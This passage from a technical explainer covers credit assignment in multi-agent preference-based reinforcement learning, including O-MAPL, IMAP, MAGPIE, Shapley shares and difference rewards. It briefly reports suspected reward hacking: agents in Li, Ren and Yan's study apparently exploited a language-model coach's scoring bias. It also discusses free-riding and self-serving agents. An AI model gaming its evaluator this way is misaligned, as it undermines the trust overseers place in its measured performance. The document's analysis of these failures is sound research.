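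With a reward model, adding a third agent lowered the share of correct tool calls from 22.7% to 18.4% but raised the share of sensible travel plans from 70.5% to 72.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward model had to cover more text with the same number of labels, and that credit was harder to assign among three agents.

They also acknowledge that training on labels takes much more computing than training on the true reward. For separate agents in tool use, the reward-model method took ten hours on three processors, while the true reward took four hours on two. DPO takes less computing but did badly on travel planning. With larger teams and longer tasks, each label would give even less information per decision, because it covers everything every agent did. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to collect a label for every agent or every turn. Other methods, such as *O-MAPL* (2025),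 instead calculate each agent's share of the team's label.

Human labellers would probably provide a weaker signal than the program did. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* argues that people make more mistakes as teams grow and roles diverge. In a team battle game, for example, a labeller would have to weigh what the attackers, defenders and supporters all did and make a single choice.

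## Dividing a team label among the agents by calculation

A developer who has only team labels can calculate a separate training signal for each agent. One way is to build the team's score from individual agents' scores and fit the total to the labels. The other is to estimate how the team would have done if one agent had been absent or acted differently.

### Building the team's score from the agents' scores

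Researchers call the first approach value decomposition. Each agent has a function that scores its actions based on what that agent can observe. The team's score is the sum of the agents' scores, or another function that rises whenever one of them rises. The Bradley–Terry formula compares the team's total scores for the two trajectories, so the labeller still gives only one label per pair.

Because the team's score rises with each agent's score, the agents can choose separately after training. Suppose the team's score is $q_1 + 2q_2$, agent 1's two options score 5 and 2, and agent 2's options score 3 and 1. The best joint action scores 5 + 6 = 11, and the agents reach it if each picks its highest-scoring option. If agent 2's weight were negative, the team would do best when agent 2 picked its lowest-scoring option.

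In the simplest version, an agent's score for an action stays the same whatever its partner does, so the model can separate the two agents' contributions. Suppose each agent can work carefully or carelessly. In 88% of comparisons, labellers prefer two careful agents to a team where only agent 1 is careless, so agent 1's care is worth about 2 in log-odds. The figure is 95% when only agent 2 is careless, so agent 2's care is worth about 3. Adding these scores gives 5, so the model predicts that labellers will prefer two careful agents to two careless ones in 99.3% of comparisons.

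If the real figure is much lower, perhaps because one agent's care makes the other's unnecessary, no pair of separate scores can fit the labels. As with any team label, the total of 5 also can't be divided if the agents in the data are always either both careful or both careless.

### O-MAPL

*O-MAPL* applies value decomposition to a fixed dataset of team labels and trains the agents without a separate reward model. It estimates two quantities. $Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)$ is the total reward the team can expect if it takes joint action $a$ in situation $s$ and acts well afterwards. $V_{\text{tot}}(s)$ is the value of the situation before the team acts. The reward for a single step follows from these two:

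$$R(s,a) = Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a) - \gamma V_{\text{tot}}(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, discounts the future. If $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is 10, the next situation is worth 8 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the step's reward is 2.08.

Each team quantity is a weighted sum of the agents' own scores plus a constant:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i q_i + b, \qquad V_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i v_i + b, \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

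Each trajectory's total is the sum of its step rewards. The loss for each label is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty on the two totals, and a further term stops the rewards from growing without limit. A second loss keeps $V_{\text{tot}}$ consistent with $Q_{\text{tot}}$. When the weights are held fixed, the label fit has no false optima in the agents' scores. A more flexible two-layer combination loses this property, and earlier work found that it overfits small datasets.

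The last step trains a policy for each agent to imitate that agent's actions in the dataset. Each action is weighted by $e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}$, so it counts more if the team's $Q_{\text{tot}}$ exceeded $V_{\text{tot}}$ at that moment. A smaller $\beta$ makes this difference matter more. The weight is the same for all agents, so the method never trains an agent directly on its own score.

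Averaging over many examples divides the credit. Suppose two agents acted at random in the dataset, agent 1's better action raised the team's score by 1, and agent 2's actions made no difference. With $\beta = 1$, examples of agent 1's better action count about 2.7 times as much as the others, so agent 1 learns to choose it 73% of the time. Agent 2's two actions occurred equally often alongside agent 1's better action, so agent 2 stays at 50%. But if agent 2 had idled exactly when agent 1 took its better action, agent 2 would learn to idle 73% of the time. The theorem in *O-MAPL* that links each agent's policy to its own score therefore assumes that the agents acted independently in the data.

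The method also guarantees that if each agent finds its own best policy, the policies together form the best joint policy among those in which the agents act independently. This is because the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the team's objective splits into one part for each agent.

The "best" policy here is the one that most closely imitates the weighted dataset, which is not always the one that wins most often. Suppose two agents win if both go left or both go right, and the data contain all four combinations equally often. Left and right carry the same total weight for each agent, so each learns to go left half the time, and they go in different directions half the time. The guarantee still holds, because no other pair of independent policies imitates the weighted data better.

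### Results with rule-based and GPT-4o labels

The experiments used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each agent controls one unit in a battle, and simulated robots, where several agents control the joints of each robot. No human labels were available for these tasks. One set of labels came from a rule that preferred the trajectory from the better-quality dataset. GPT-4o made a second set for the StarCraft tasks. The table averages the win rates over all 19 StarCraft tasks.

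| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred trajectories | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Treat the team label as each agent's own label | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Fit a reward model first, then train | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Add up the agents' scores with equal weights | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| *O-MAPL*, with learned weights | 35.1% | 38.5% |

Giving every agent the team label as if it were its own did worse than plain imitation. Fitting a sum of the agents' scores to the team label raised that result by nine or ten points, and learning a weight for each agent's score added about three more. Learned weights did better than equal weights by about 2% on two of the three robot tasks and by 32% on the third, a hopping robot.

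GPT-4o labeled 2,000 pairs per task for about $42 in total, or roughly a tenth of a cent per pair. Its labels led to higher win rates than the rule-based labels in 18 of the 19 tasks, probably because the rule was based only on where a trajectory came from and so could favor a battle that a good team had happened to lose.

The prompt gave GPT-4o each unit's final health, the deaths on each side and the length of the battle, but not the units' actions. It also told the model to prefer outcomes that preserved the allies' health. A unit that hides from the fighting keeps its health, so these labels could favour some free-riding as long as the team still wins.

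### A separate signal for each agent

The same three researchers, Bui, Mai and Nguyen, later used the agents' scores directly in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which considers teams that receive a reward only at the end of each attempt. Their method, IMAP, compares attempts, labels the one with the higher reward as preferred, and fits a weighted sum of the agents' scores to these labels. The agents keep playing during training, so new comparisons are added as they improve.

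IMAP then calculates two learning signals. The team's advantage, which measures how much better the team did than expected, trains a central network that estimates the value of each situation. Each agent's policy trains on a local advantage, which combines the reward from that agent's own score with the change in the team's estimated value. Two agents can therefore receive different signals for the same moment, although both include the team's progress.

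Bui and colleagues state that a weighted sum of the agents' separate updates equals the update for the whole team. The equality is exact only if one agent's action does not affect the other agents' signals. That is hard to guarantee in a battle, where a unit's move changes what its allies face next.

The table shows win rates in battles of ten units against ten for two of the three StarCraft factions.

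| Training | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 23.1% | 10.4% |
| Estimated step rewards | 28.2% | 21.0% |
| IMAP, one shared advantage | 36.2% | 26.2% |
| IMAP, separate advantages | 38.2% | 27.8% |

Learning from comparisons accounts for most of the improvement over estimated step rewards. Separate advantages added about two points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Labels from a small language model, Qwen-4B, raised the Terran win rate from 46.8% to 55.5% in five-against-five battles and from 19.7% to 26.3% in ten-against-eleven battles, but made no difference in ten-against-ten battles.

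### When the better agent is on the losing side

A team's trajectory can win a comparison even though one agent did worse in it than in the losing trajectory. If every agent imitates the winning trajectory, that agent learns from its worse performance. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding one label per agent, which records the trajectory in which that agent did better. A team of five needs six labels per pair of trajectories, including the team label.

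A predictor learns from these labels to score how well each agent did, and the method converts the scores into weights. Suppose one agent scores 1 and its partner scores 0. In a winning trajectory, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so training mainly encourages what the better agent did. In a losing trajectory, the method swaps the weights, so training mainly discourages what the worse agent did.

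The formula reduces the penalty for good behaviour in a losing trajectory but doesn't reward it, because every agent still moves at least slightly away from what it did there. An agent that played well in the losing trajectory and badly in the winning one therefore learns little from the pair, even though its own label shows which behaviour was better.

Kou and colleagues tested the method on 24 StarCraft datasets in which they mixed stronger and weaker agents. It had a higher average return than every other preference-based method on 17 datasets and beat a method trained on the true team reward on 19. The extra labels probably explain the second result, because the team reward doesn't show which agents played well. A script produced these labels based on which policy controlled each agent, so they were more accurate than a person's would be.

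Reversing the weights seemed to help. On one low-quality dataset, the average return fell from 9.46 to 6.82 without it. But the four averages reported for the unreversed version are also reported for a different variant, so at least one set is probably wrong.

All the agents share the goal of winning the battle, and an individual label records only how well one of them played, so the disagreement here is about performance rather than interests.

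### Shapley shares and difference rewards

Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened without an agent. Suppose a team scores 0 with no agents, 6 with agent 1 alone, 0 with agent 2 alone and 10 with both.

An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result without that agent. Agent 1's is 10 − 0 = 10, and agent 2's is 10 − 6 = 4. The two rewards add up to 14, more than the team produced, because both agents get credit for the part that required them both.

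The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages the amount an agent adds to the team's result across every order in which the agents could join. Agent 1 adds 6 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, for an average of 8. Agent 2 adds 0 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, for an average of 2. Shapley shares always add up to the team's result minus the result with no agents.

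| Situation | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both | Shapley shares | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 improves agent 1's work | 6 | 0 | 10 | 8, 2 | 10, 4 |
| Either could do the whole job | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Each needs the other | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5, 5 | 10, 10 |
| Agent 2 gets in the way | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8, −2 | 6, −4 |

Difference rewards encourage each agent to improve the team's result. Agent 2 can't change the 6 that agent 1 would score alone, so if agent 2 raises the team's result by 1, its reward rises by 1. Shapley shares also reward an agent for what it would score alone, and can therefore encourage it to lower the team's result. Suppose agent 2 changed its approach and scored 6 alone, but the team scored only 8. Its Shapley share would rise from 2 to 4, while its difference reward would fall from 4 to 2.

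Both calculations use only differences between scores, so they don't need a zero point, which preference labels don't provide. But they also require scores for incomplete teams, and a reward model fitted only to full teams may score these inaccurately. The developer should therefore include some trajectories with incomplete teams among those that labellers compare.

### Counterfactual credit in teams of language models

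*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a language model to act as both a planner and the workers that carry out its subtasks. The paper calls its method Shapley-based, but the formula is a difference reward. It is the score of the final answer (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the score after masking one worker's contribution. The other workers' messages stay the same, so the calculation does not account for how a teammate might have compensated.

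Each worker trains on a mixture of the team's result, its own credit and a score for valid tool calls. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits. Across four question-answering benchmarks, the method averaged 32.6, compared with 30.8 for a similar method that gives every agent the team's result. On one benchmark, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.0% to 47.6%, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0%, and crediting both raised it to 50.8%.

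After training, 13.0% of worker calls helped and 4.4% did harm, compared with 11.0% and 5.5% before. Removing any one of the remaining calls, more than 80% of the total, would not have changed whether the answer was correct. Some were presumably useless, but others may have duplicated work that mattered, and a difference reward can't distinguish the two.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose to combine true Shapley shares with rewards for individual messages. If agent $i$ has a share of $\phi_i$ and sends $k_i$ messages, message $t$ receives

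$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s}_i)\right).$$

A judge, such as a language model, sets $s_{i,t}$ to +1 if the message advanced the agent's contribution, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it worked against it. The agent's average label is $\bar{s}_i$, and $\lambda$ controls how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent with a share of 0.8 sends four messages labelled +1, +1, 0 and −1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the messages receive credits of 0.32, 0.32, 0.16 and 0, which add up to 0.8. A mistaken label therefore moves credit among that agent's messages but doesn't change what the other agents get.

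If the agent's share is negative, the messages that advanced its harmful contribution receive the largest penalties.

When the team fails completely, there is no credit to divide, so Yang and colleagues instead look for the first message that put the team off track and pair it with a better alternative. This gives a preference label for that one message. To find it, they suggest a binary search, which needs about four checks for a trajectory of 16 messages. But they also allow later messages to repair an error, and a binary search can miss the first error if the team recovered and then failed again.

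Exact Shapley shares require a result for every possible subset of the team, or 8 results for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Sampling some of the orders in which agents could join takes less computation but is less accurate. Shapley shares and difference rewards both depend on what replaces an absent agent. In the example above, agent 2's difference reward is 4 if nothing replaces it and 0 if an equally good model does.

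Yang and colleagues argue that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. This is true of an agent that only copies its partner's output, because that agent would produce nothing alone. Two agents that could each do the whole job would still get a credit of 5 each (second row of the table above). The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether these signals would train better teams.

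### Credit for several objectives

Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended counterfactual credit to teams with more than one objective. The "preferences" in their title are weights on objectives, not labels. In their experiments, small teams of simulated agents had to complete a task, such as moving into formation, while using little energy.

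The method calculates each agent's credit separately for each objective. It compares the value of the agent's action with the average value of the actions the agent might have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed. Suppose moving towards a target is 3 better than average for the task and 2 worse for energy. With equal weights, the agent's combined credit is +0.5, so training encourages the move, but with weights of 0.3 for the task and 0.7 for energy, the credit is −0.5 and training discourages it.

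The team has a fixed set of weights, but each agent learns its own. The agents update their policies using their own weights and play again. The method scores the new attempt with the team's weights, then adjusts each agent's weights in the direction that would have improved this score. One agent could learn to concentrate on the task while another saved energy, if that division improved the team's score. In a second version, an agent's weights also change with its situation.

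Xia and Herrmann measured hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies offers better trade-offs between the objectives. On four tasks, a method with separate credit for each objective but no individual weights scored 4% to 15% higher than the best method without counterfactual credit. Learning individual weights that change with the situation added only another 0.4% to 1.6%. The weights may matter more in tasks where the agents have more distinct roles.

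Someone outside the team has to decide how much energy a completed task is worth, because the agents can learn to act on that trade-off but cannot change it.

### Checking whether there is a team objective

All these methods assume that the team's result can be scored from a single standpoint, even if the score combines several objectives. Both *O-MAPL* and the paper by Bui and colleagues list their focus on cooperative tasks as a limitation. If the agents serve different parties, the developer has to choose how to score the team before dividing the score, and that choice can reverse the sign of an agent's credit.

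The table illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. It counts cooperating as an agent's contribution and defecting as its absence, and lists the Shapley shares for four possible team scores.

| Team's score | Both defect | Only agent 1 cooperates | Only agent 2 cooperates | Both cooperate | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2, 2 |
| Minimum payoff | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1, 1 |
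| Agent 1's payoff | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | −1.5, 3.5 |
| Agent 2's payoff | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3.5, −1.5 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the shares add up to the gain from mutual cooperation. But agent 1's cooperation is worth 2 under the first score and −1.5 under the third. Training on the third row's shares would teach agent 1 to defect and agent 2 to cooperate.

A developer can check whether the parties share an objective by having each party's labeller judge the same pair of outcomes many times. If both labellers follow the same reward and make independent mistakes, each picks the better outcome at least half the time, so they must agree at least half the time, even if one is much more careless. When comparing mutual cooperation with exploitation, labellers who follow agent 1's and agent 2's payoffs would agree only about 16% of the time, which no single team reward could produce.

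Agreement on one pair proves much less, since both labellers would also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. So the developer has to test pairs where the parties' interests might conflict. If the developer pools the labels without this check, conflicting labels can cancel out, leaving a method that divides the difference in score with nothing to assign to either agent.

### Why correct credit can still be unfair

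Shapley shares are considered fair because they meet several reasonable conditions. Agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares add up to the total. These conditions concern only how to divide the team's score, not whether the score counts the right things.

In the earlier example of two companies that each lend an agent to a programming project, suppose the first agent does all the work at its own company's expense. If the team's score is the quality of the program and the second agent could not have contributed anything, the first agent correctly gets all the credit. Training then encourages it to keep doing the work, but the credit doesn't compensate its company, which keeps paying the whole bill.

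*Shapley-Coop* (2025) is closer to compensation. It starts with self-interested language-model agents, each with its own reward, and redistributes those rewards according to Shapley shares. This gives an agent a reason to help even when the immediate benefit goes to another agent. The method requires payoffs that the agents can transfer and a total that all the parties accept.

For two agents with transferable payoffs, Shapley shares match the bargaining solutions described earlier if each agent's fallback is what it could achieve alone. In the example with shares of 8 and 2, the fallbacks are 6 and 0, and each agent gets its fallback plus half of the remaining 4. Shapley shares therefore have the same weakness as bargaining solutions, which is that they depend on the fallbacks. If agent 1 came to depend on agent 2 and could achieve nothing alone, agent 2's share would rise from 2 to 5 even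 though the team produced no more.

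## Labelling each agent's contribution separately

An agent-level label identifies the trajectory, out of two, in which a given agent contributed more to the shared goal. It is easy to confuse with an own-payoff label, which identifies the trajectory in which that agent gained more, because both kinds are assigned separately to each agent.

In the earlier example, two companies each lend an agent to a programming project. Suppose agent 1 could run extra tests, which would cost its company 30 in computing time and make the program worth 20 more to each company. Agent 2 does the same work either way.

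| Kind of label | Agent 1's label favours | Agent 2's label favours |
|---|---|---|
| Own-payoff | No tests (20 − 30 = −10) | Tests (+20) |
| Agent-level | Tests | Neither |

The tests leave agent 1's company worse off but improve the program, so the two kinds of label train agent 1 to do opposite things. Agent 2's company benefits from the tests, but agent 2 contributed nothing to them, so its agent-level label is a tie.

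Like team labels, agent-level labels take the shared goal as given, so they ignore the 30 that agent 1's company pays.

### One evaluator for each agent

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (August 2026) presents MAGPIE, a method in which every agent has its own evaluator. The evaluator compares two short segments of the team's play and picks the one in which its agent served the team better. A separate reward model for each agent learns to reproduce these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula.

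MAGPIE then adds up the models' rewards and trains all the agents on the total using QMIX, a standard value-decomposition algorithm for cooperative teams. At regular intervals, each evaluator labels another 300 pairs from the agents' stored play, and the method recalculates past rewards with the updated models. The agents never train directly on their own reward models. The separate labels are used to build a better team reward, which QMIX then divides among the agents again.

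The researchers tested MAGPIE on three small simulated tasks and a mobile-phone production line. In one task, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding. In another, a speaker that can't move directs a listener to a target that only the speaker knows. On the production line, three agents run component mounting, assembly and testing, and each chooses a low, medium or high speed. The team's reward rises by 0.5 for every finished phone, falls by 1 for every item that overflows a buffer, and falls slightly for energy use.

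MAGPIE's final results were close to those of QMIX trained on the true reward in all four settings, although it learned slightly more slowly and finished slightly lower in the landmark task. It also beat two methods that learn from team labels, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers chose the team label at random whenever the agents' own labels disagreed, to imitate an overloaded human. If three agents' labels were unrelated, that would happen in three-quarters of the pairs. Real team labels may be much better.

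The evaluators were all automated rules. For example, the rule for the assembly agent rewards finished phones and efficient work at the agent's station, and subtracts points for overflows at that station or the next one. Writing such a rule takes much the same knowledge as writing a reward function, which preference labels are supposed to make unnecessary. The experiments therefore show that the method can combine good agent-level labels, but they don't show that people can supply those labels.

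### What the theorems guarantee

The theory begins with an idealised procedure in which one agent at a time tries another strategy while the others keep theirs, and switches if its evaluator prefers the result. The main assumption is that the evaluator prefers the result exactly when the switch raises the team's expected return. Every switch then raises that return, so the agents never repeat a combination of strategies, and with a finite number of strategies they must eventually stop. At that point no agent can raise the team's expected return by changing alone, so the agents are in a Nash equilibrium of the game in which they all receive the team's return.

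The proof also needs long segments. The paper's formula requires 528 steps per segment if rewards are at most 1 in size, the discount factor is 0.99, and the returns of any two segments differ by at least 1. The experiments used segments of 3 to 20 steps.

Other theorems cover the practical version, which doesn't depend on the segment length. If every reward model matches its evaluator perfectly, any joint strategy that maximises the sum of the models' outputs is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. This result also assumes that when an agent improves by its own evaluator's standard, any fall in the other agents' total reward is smaller than the rise in its own.

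With a limited number of labels, the result is an approximate equilibrium. If there are $n$ agents and no reward model is off by more than $\epsilon_r$ at any step, the most an agent could gain by switching is

$$\frac{2n\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With three agents, errors of up to 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 6, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100. The errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so quadrupling the labels would halve this to 3.

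An evaluator who meets the main assumption agrees with a perfect team label whenever only one agent has changed. So the evaluator has to know how the whole team did, and the theory gives no reason to expect separate evaluators to do better than one. The argument for separate evaluators is that, in practice, people may judge a single role more reliably than a whole team.

### Two equilibria worth 10 and 6

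A Nash equilibrium can be a poor result even when the agents' interests are identical. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0 | 6 |

If both choose B, either agent would cut the payoff from 6 to 0 by switching alone, so both evaluators correctly reject the switch and the idealised procedure stops at 6. If the agents start with different choices and agent 1 moves first, it copies agent 2, so the final payoff is 10 or 6 depending on agent 2's starting choice.

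Maximising the sum of the reward models is not necessarily safer, even though it considers all the joint strategies at once. The main assumption ties the evaluators' rewards to the team's return only when one agent changes strategy, and getting from one equilibrium to the other takes two changes. Suppose the evaluators' rewards are as follows.

| Outcome | Agent 1's evaluator | Agent 2's evaluator | Sum | True payoff |
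|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Both choose B | 12 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Different choices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both evaluators correctly judge every change by a single agent, so these rewards satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Training on the sum still selects the equilibrium worth 6.

The paper's appendix proves that a simplified version of the training finds the best joint strategy for the learned rewards, which could be the wrong strategy, as in this example. The proof also assumes that the value of each joint action is a sum of separate scores for the agents. No such scores fit the true payoffs here, because they would give the two matching outcomes the same total as the two mismatched ones, and the true totals are 16 and 0.

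Agents that explore at random would probably still find the better equilibrium in this game, since A is the better choice whenever the partner picks A more than 37.5% of the time. But random exploration can't be relied on in every game, and Garrido-Merchán shows that in games with a shared payoff, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best outcome. Agents stay in the worse equilibrium because abandoning a convention alone is risky. A developer could address this by adding some team labels on pairs of outcomes that differ in several agents' choices. A single accurate comparison of "both choose A" with "both choose B" would show which is better.

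### Marking good and poor boats

An evaluator can also compare agents with each other. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulate five uncrewed boats defending an island from five faster attackers. After each episode, the evaluator marks every defender as good or poor. Each pairing of a good boat with a poor one becomes a comparison for the Bradley–Terry model, so an episode with three good boats and two poor ones gives six comparisons.

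The researchers distinguish three kinds of feedback, and tested one criterion for each:

- Feedback on a boat's own conduct, tested by whether it stayed inside a set area.
- Feedback on how boats interact, tested by whether they avoided crossing each other's paths dangerously.
- Feedback on team strategy, tested by whether each defender took on a different attacker.

These categories are meant to help evaluators organise what they notice, and the training treats all three alike. Although Kim and colleagues describe the evaluator as a large language model, ChatGPT only wrote a script that applied fixed criteria to the episode logs. The labels were therefore far more consistent than a person's or a language model's own judgements would be.

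The table shows how often reward models trained on each type of label predicted the preferences correctly.

| Criterion | Team-level labels | Agent-level labels | Agent-level labels, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying inside the area | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Not crossing paths | 80.6% | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| One attacker per defender | 84.0% | 94.7% | 91.0% |

Agent-level labels made no difference when each boat's conduct could be judged alone, and helped most when the problem involved particular boats within the group. For the two criteria that involved several boats, agent-level labels remained more accurate than team labels even after the researchers flipped a tenth of them at random. But labelling five boats gives more information than labelling the team once, so the comparison doesn't show which type is better for the same amount of labelling work.

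The researchers then trained the boats on their original reward plus the learned one. The boats satisfied each criterion more often, by about 5 to 8 percentage points. Their success rate in defending the island rose from 85.3% to 89.5% with the crossing labels and 88.7% with the assignment labels, but barely changed with the area labels (84.7%). Kim and colleagues didn't train boats on team-level labels, so it is unclear how much of this improvement depended on labelling each boat's contribution separately.

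When the weight on the learned reward was at least five times the highest level that left performance stable, the boats never defended the island successfully. Staying inside the area had a slight negative correlation with the original reward (−0.22), so an evaluator who marks boats by a rule of conduct may be labelling something other than their contribution to the defence.

### Ranking states from each agent's position

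*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge individual steps. The model reads a description of the situation before and after a step, with one agent marked as "ego" and the others as teammates, and ranks the two situations by whether the ego agent's action helped the team. If one agent acts well and another badly in the same step, the model can rank the later situation higher for the first agent and the earlier one higher for the second, whereas a single team ranking would have to let the two actions cancel out.

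A scoring function learns from these rankings, and an agent's reward is the score after its action minus the score before it. An agent that stays still gets 0, so it can't collect rewards for its partner's progress.

Using the difference in scores limits the damage from ranking errors if the developer asks the model about each pair several times. If the model prefers the later situation in 90% of its answers, the fitted difference is about 2.2. At 60% it is 0.4, and at 50% it is zero. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, proves that with this method inconsistent rankings produce uninformative rewards, when they might otherwise have misled the agent. The method doesn't help with consistent mistakes. If the model prefers the wrong situation in 90% of its answers, the difference is 2.2 in the wrong direction.

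Lin and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Two agents had to press two switches to open a door, a healer and a rubble-clearer had to rescue victims together, and five pistons had to push a ball across the screen. With GPT-4o as the labeller, the agents reached the best possible return in the switch and rescue tasks and learned faster than agents trained on the team's reward. GPT-4o handled the physics of the piston task less well. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, worked in the rescue and piston tasks but failed in the switch task.

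Asking the same question more than once helped when single answers were unreliable. In the switch task with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model, learning was slow with one answer per pair, but two answers were enough to reach the best return. In a separate test with artificial errors, four answers per pair, each right 80% of the time, also gave the best return. However, the researchers flipped those answers at random, and repetition handles random errors best.

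For the switch task, the prompt instructs the model to assume the teammate will take the best action for the team. This stops each agent from waiting to see which switch the other will choose. The same assumption also changes the label in the game with payoffs of 10 and 6. When both agents are choosing B, an evaluator that assumes agent 2 will move to A approves of agent 1 moving to A. That can get the agents out of the worse equilibrium, but it violates MAGPIE's main assumption, because the payoff falls to 0 if only agent 1 moves. An agent trained this way may do badly with a partner that doesn't take the best action for the team.

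### When an evaluator favours its own agent

An evaluator assigned to one agent may give too much weight to what that agent does. On the production line, an evaluator who looked only at the first station's output would favour running that station at full speed, even if the parts overflowed the next station's buffer. MAGPIE's rule for the first station avoids this by penalising overflows at the next one.

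MAGPIE also adds a penalty when a label conflicts with the estimated total for the team. Suppose an agent's evaluator prefers trajectory A to trajectory B. The agent's own reward model scores A 3 points higher than B, but the other agents' models score it a combined 5 points lower, so the estimated team total is 2 points lower for A. The penalty is proportional to this 2-point gap.

The penalty can give more influence to labels that favour one agent at the group's expense, although the paper presents it as protection against them. The label is fixed, so the reward model can reduce the penalty only by raising the team's estimated total for A. If the agent's own model raises its rating of A from 3 to 5, the penalty disappears. This helps if the label is right and the estimates are wrong, but not if the evaluator is biased.

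Removing the penalty made little difference in the landmark task, apart from slight instability late in training. The researchers attribute the small difference to their rules, which already took the team's interests into account. The experiment therefore didn't test how well the penalty works when labels are self-serving.

Ben-Gal and Tong analyse a related bias in systems where several language models answer a question and a router picks one answer. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time. If only the selected agent gets the reward, agent 1 gains 0.6 on average by getting chosen over agent 2, while the team loses 0.3. They prove that this kind of reward pushes an agent to increase its own expected reward at its competitors' expense.

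A contribution signal avoids the problem by subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer. Its average effect on the agents is in the same direction as a shared reward's, so its only advantage is less noise. In an experiment with nine agents, one such signal led to faster learning than a shared reward and worked at twice the learning rate.

Evaluators can also be biased without favouring any agent. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) used a language model as a coach to score every action from 0 to 10. In a data-science pipeline, the coach had access to error messages, so it could attribute a failure to the agent that hadn't saved a file rather than the one that later couldn't find it. The success rate on held-out tasks rose from 50.0% to 66.7%.

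The coach, however, gave higher scores on tasks that involved predicting a number than on those that involved choosing a category. With further training, success on the number tasks stayed at 87.5%, while success on the category tasks fell from 56.2% back to the original 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference. But the fall was two attempts out of 16 in a single training run, so it could easily be chance.

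### More labels and different roles

Labelling each agent separately requires more labels as the team grows. MAGPIE uses 300 pairs per agent in each session, so it needs 900 labels for a team of three and 1,800 for a team of six. Methods that compare agents with each other can need far more. *DPM* has a language model compare individual agents' contributions as well as whole trajectories. Kou and colleagues calculate that *DPM* needs a label for every pair of agents at every step of both trajectories. For five agents and 20 steps, that is 400 labels per pair of trajectories, compared with five if the evaluator only compares each agent with itself.

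Agents with the same role can share labels. Lin and colleagues trained one scoring function for all five pistons on a total of 1,000 pairs, but needed 2,000 pairs each for the healer and the rubble-clearer.

Comparing agents is also difficult when their roles differ. An evaluator can say which of two identical boats kept better to its area, but it is much harder to say whether a speaker contributed more than a listener when each needs the other. If evaluators mark each agent as good or poor, an episode in which every agent does badly contains no good–poor pair, so it provides no training signal for the reward model.

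Each of MAGPIE's evaluators compares an agent only with itself, so none has to compare roles. But the method then adds up the reward models, which does compare roles. As with welfare labels, a more consistent evaluator produces larger fitted rewards, so its agent counts for more in the total. The theorem on approximate equilibria assumes that every model has learned its evaluator's rewards on the same scale, which these labels can't establish.

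## Whether a party, an outsider or a language model does the ranking

Two labellers can follow the same instruction and still disagree because one of them has something to gain. Suppose one person has 6 euros, another has nothing, and a labeller must pick the fairer way for them to share 12 more. Splitting the new money equally leaves them with 12 and 6, while giving 9 to the poorer person leaves each with 9. The total is 18 either way, and either division could be called equal, depending on whether equality applies to the new money or to the final amounts. A party, meaning a labeller whose own payoff depends on the outcome, has a reason to choose the interpretation that pays it more. A spectator has no such reason but must still choose an interpretation.

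### Ranking before knowing one's position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed making parties judge impartially by having them choose from behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which position they will occupy. Rawls expected people in that situation to protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise total welfare.

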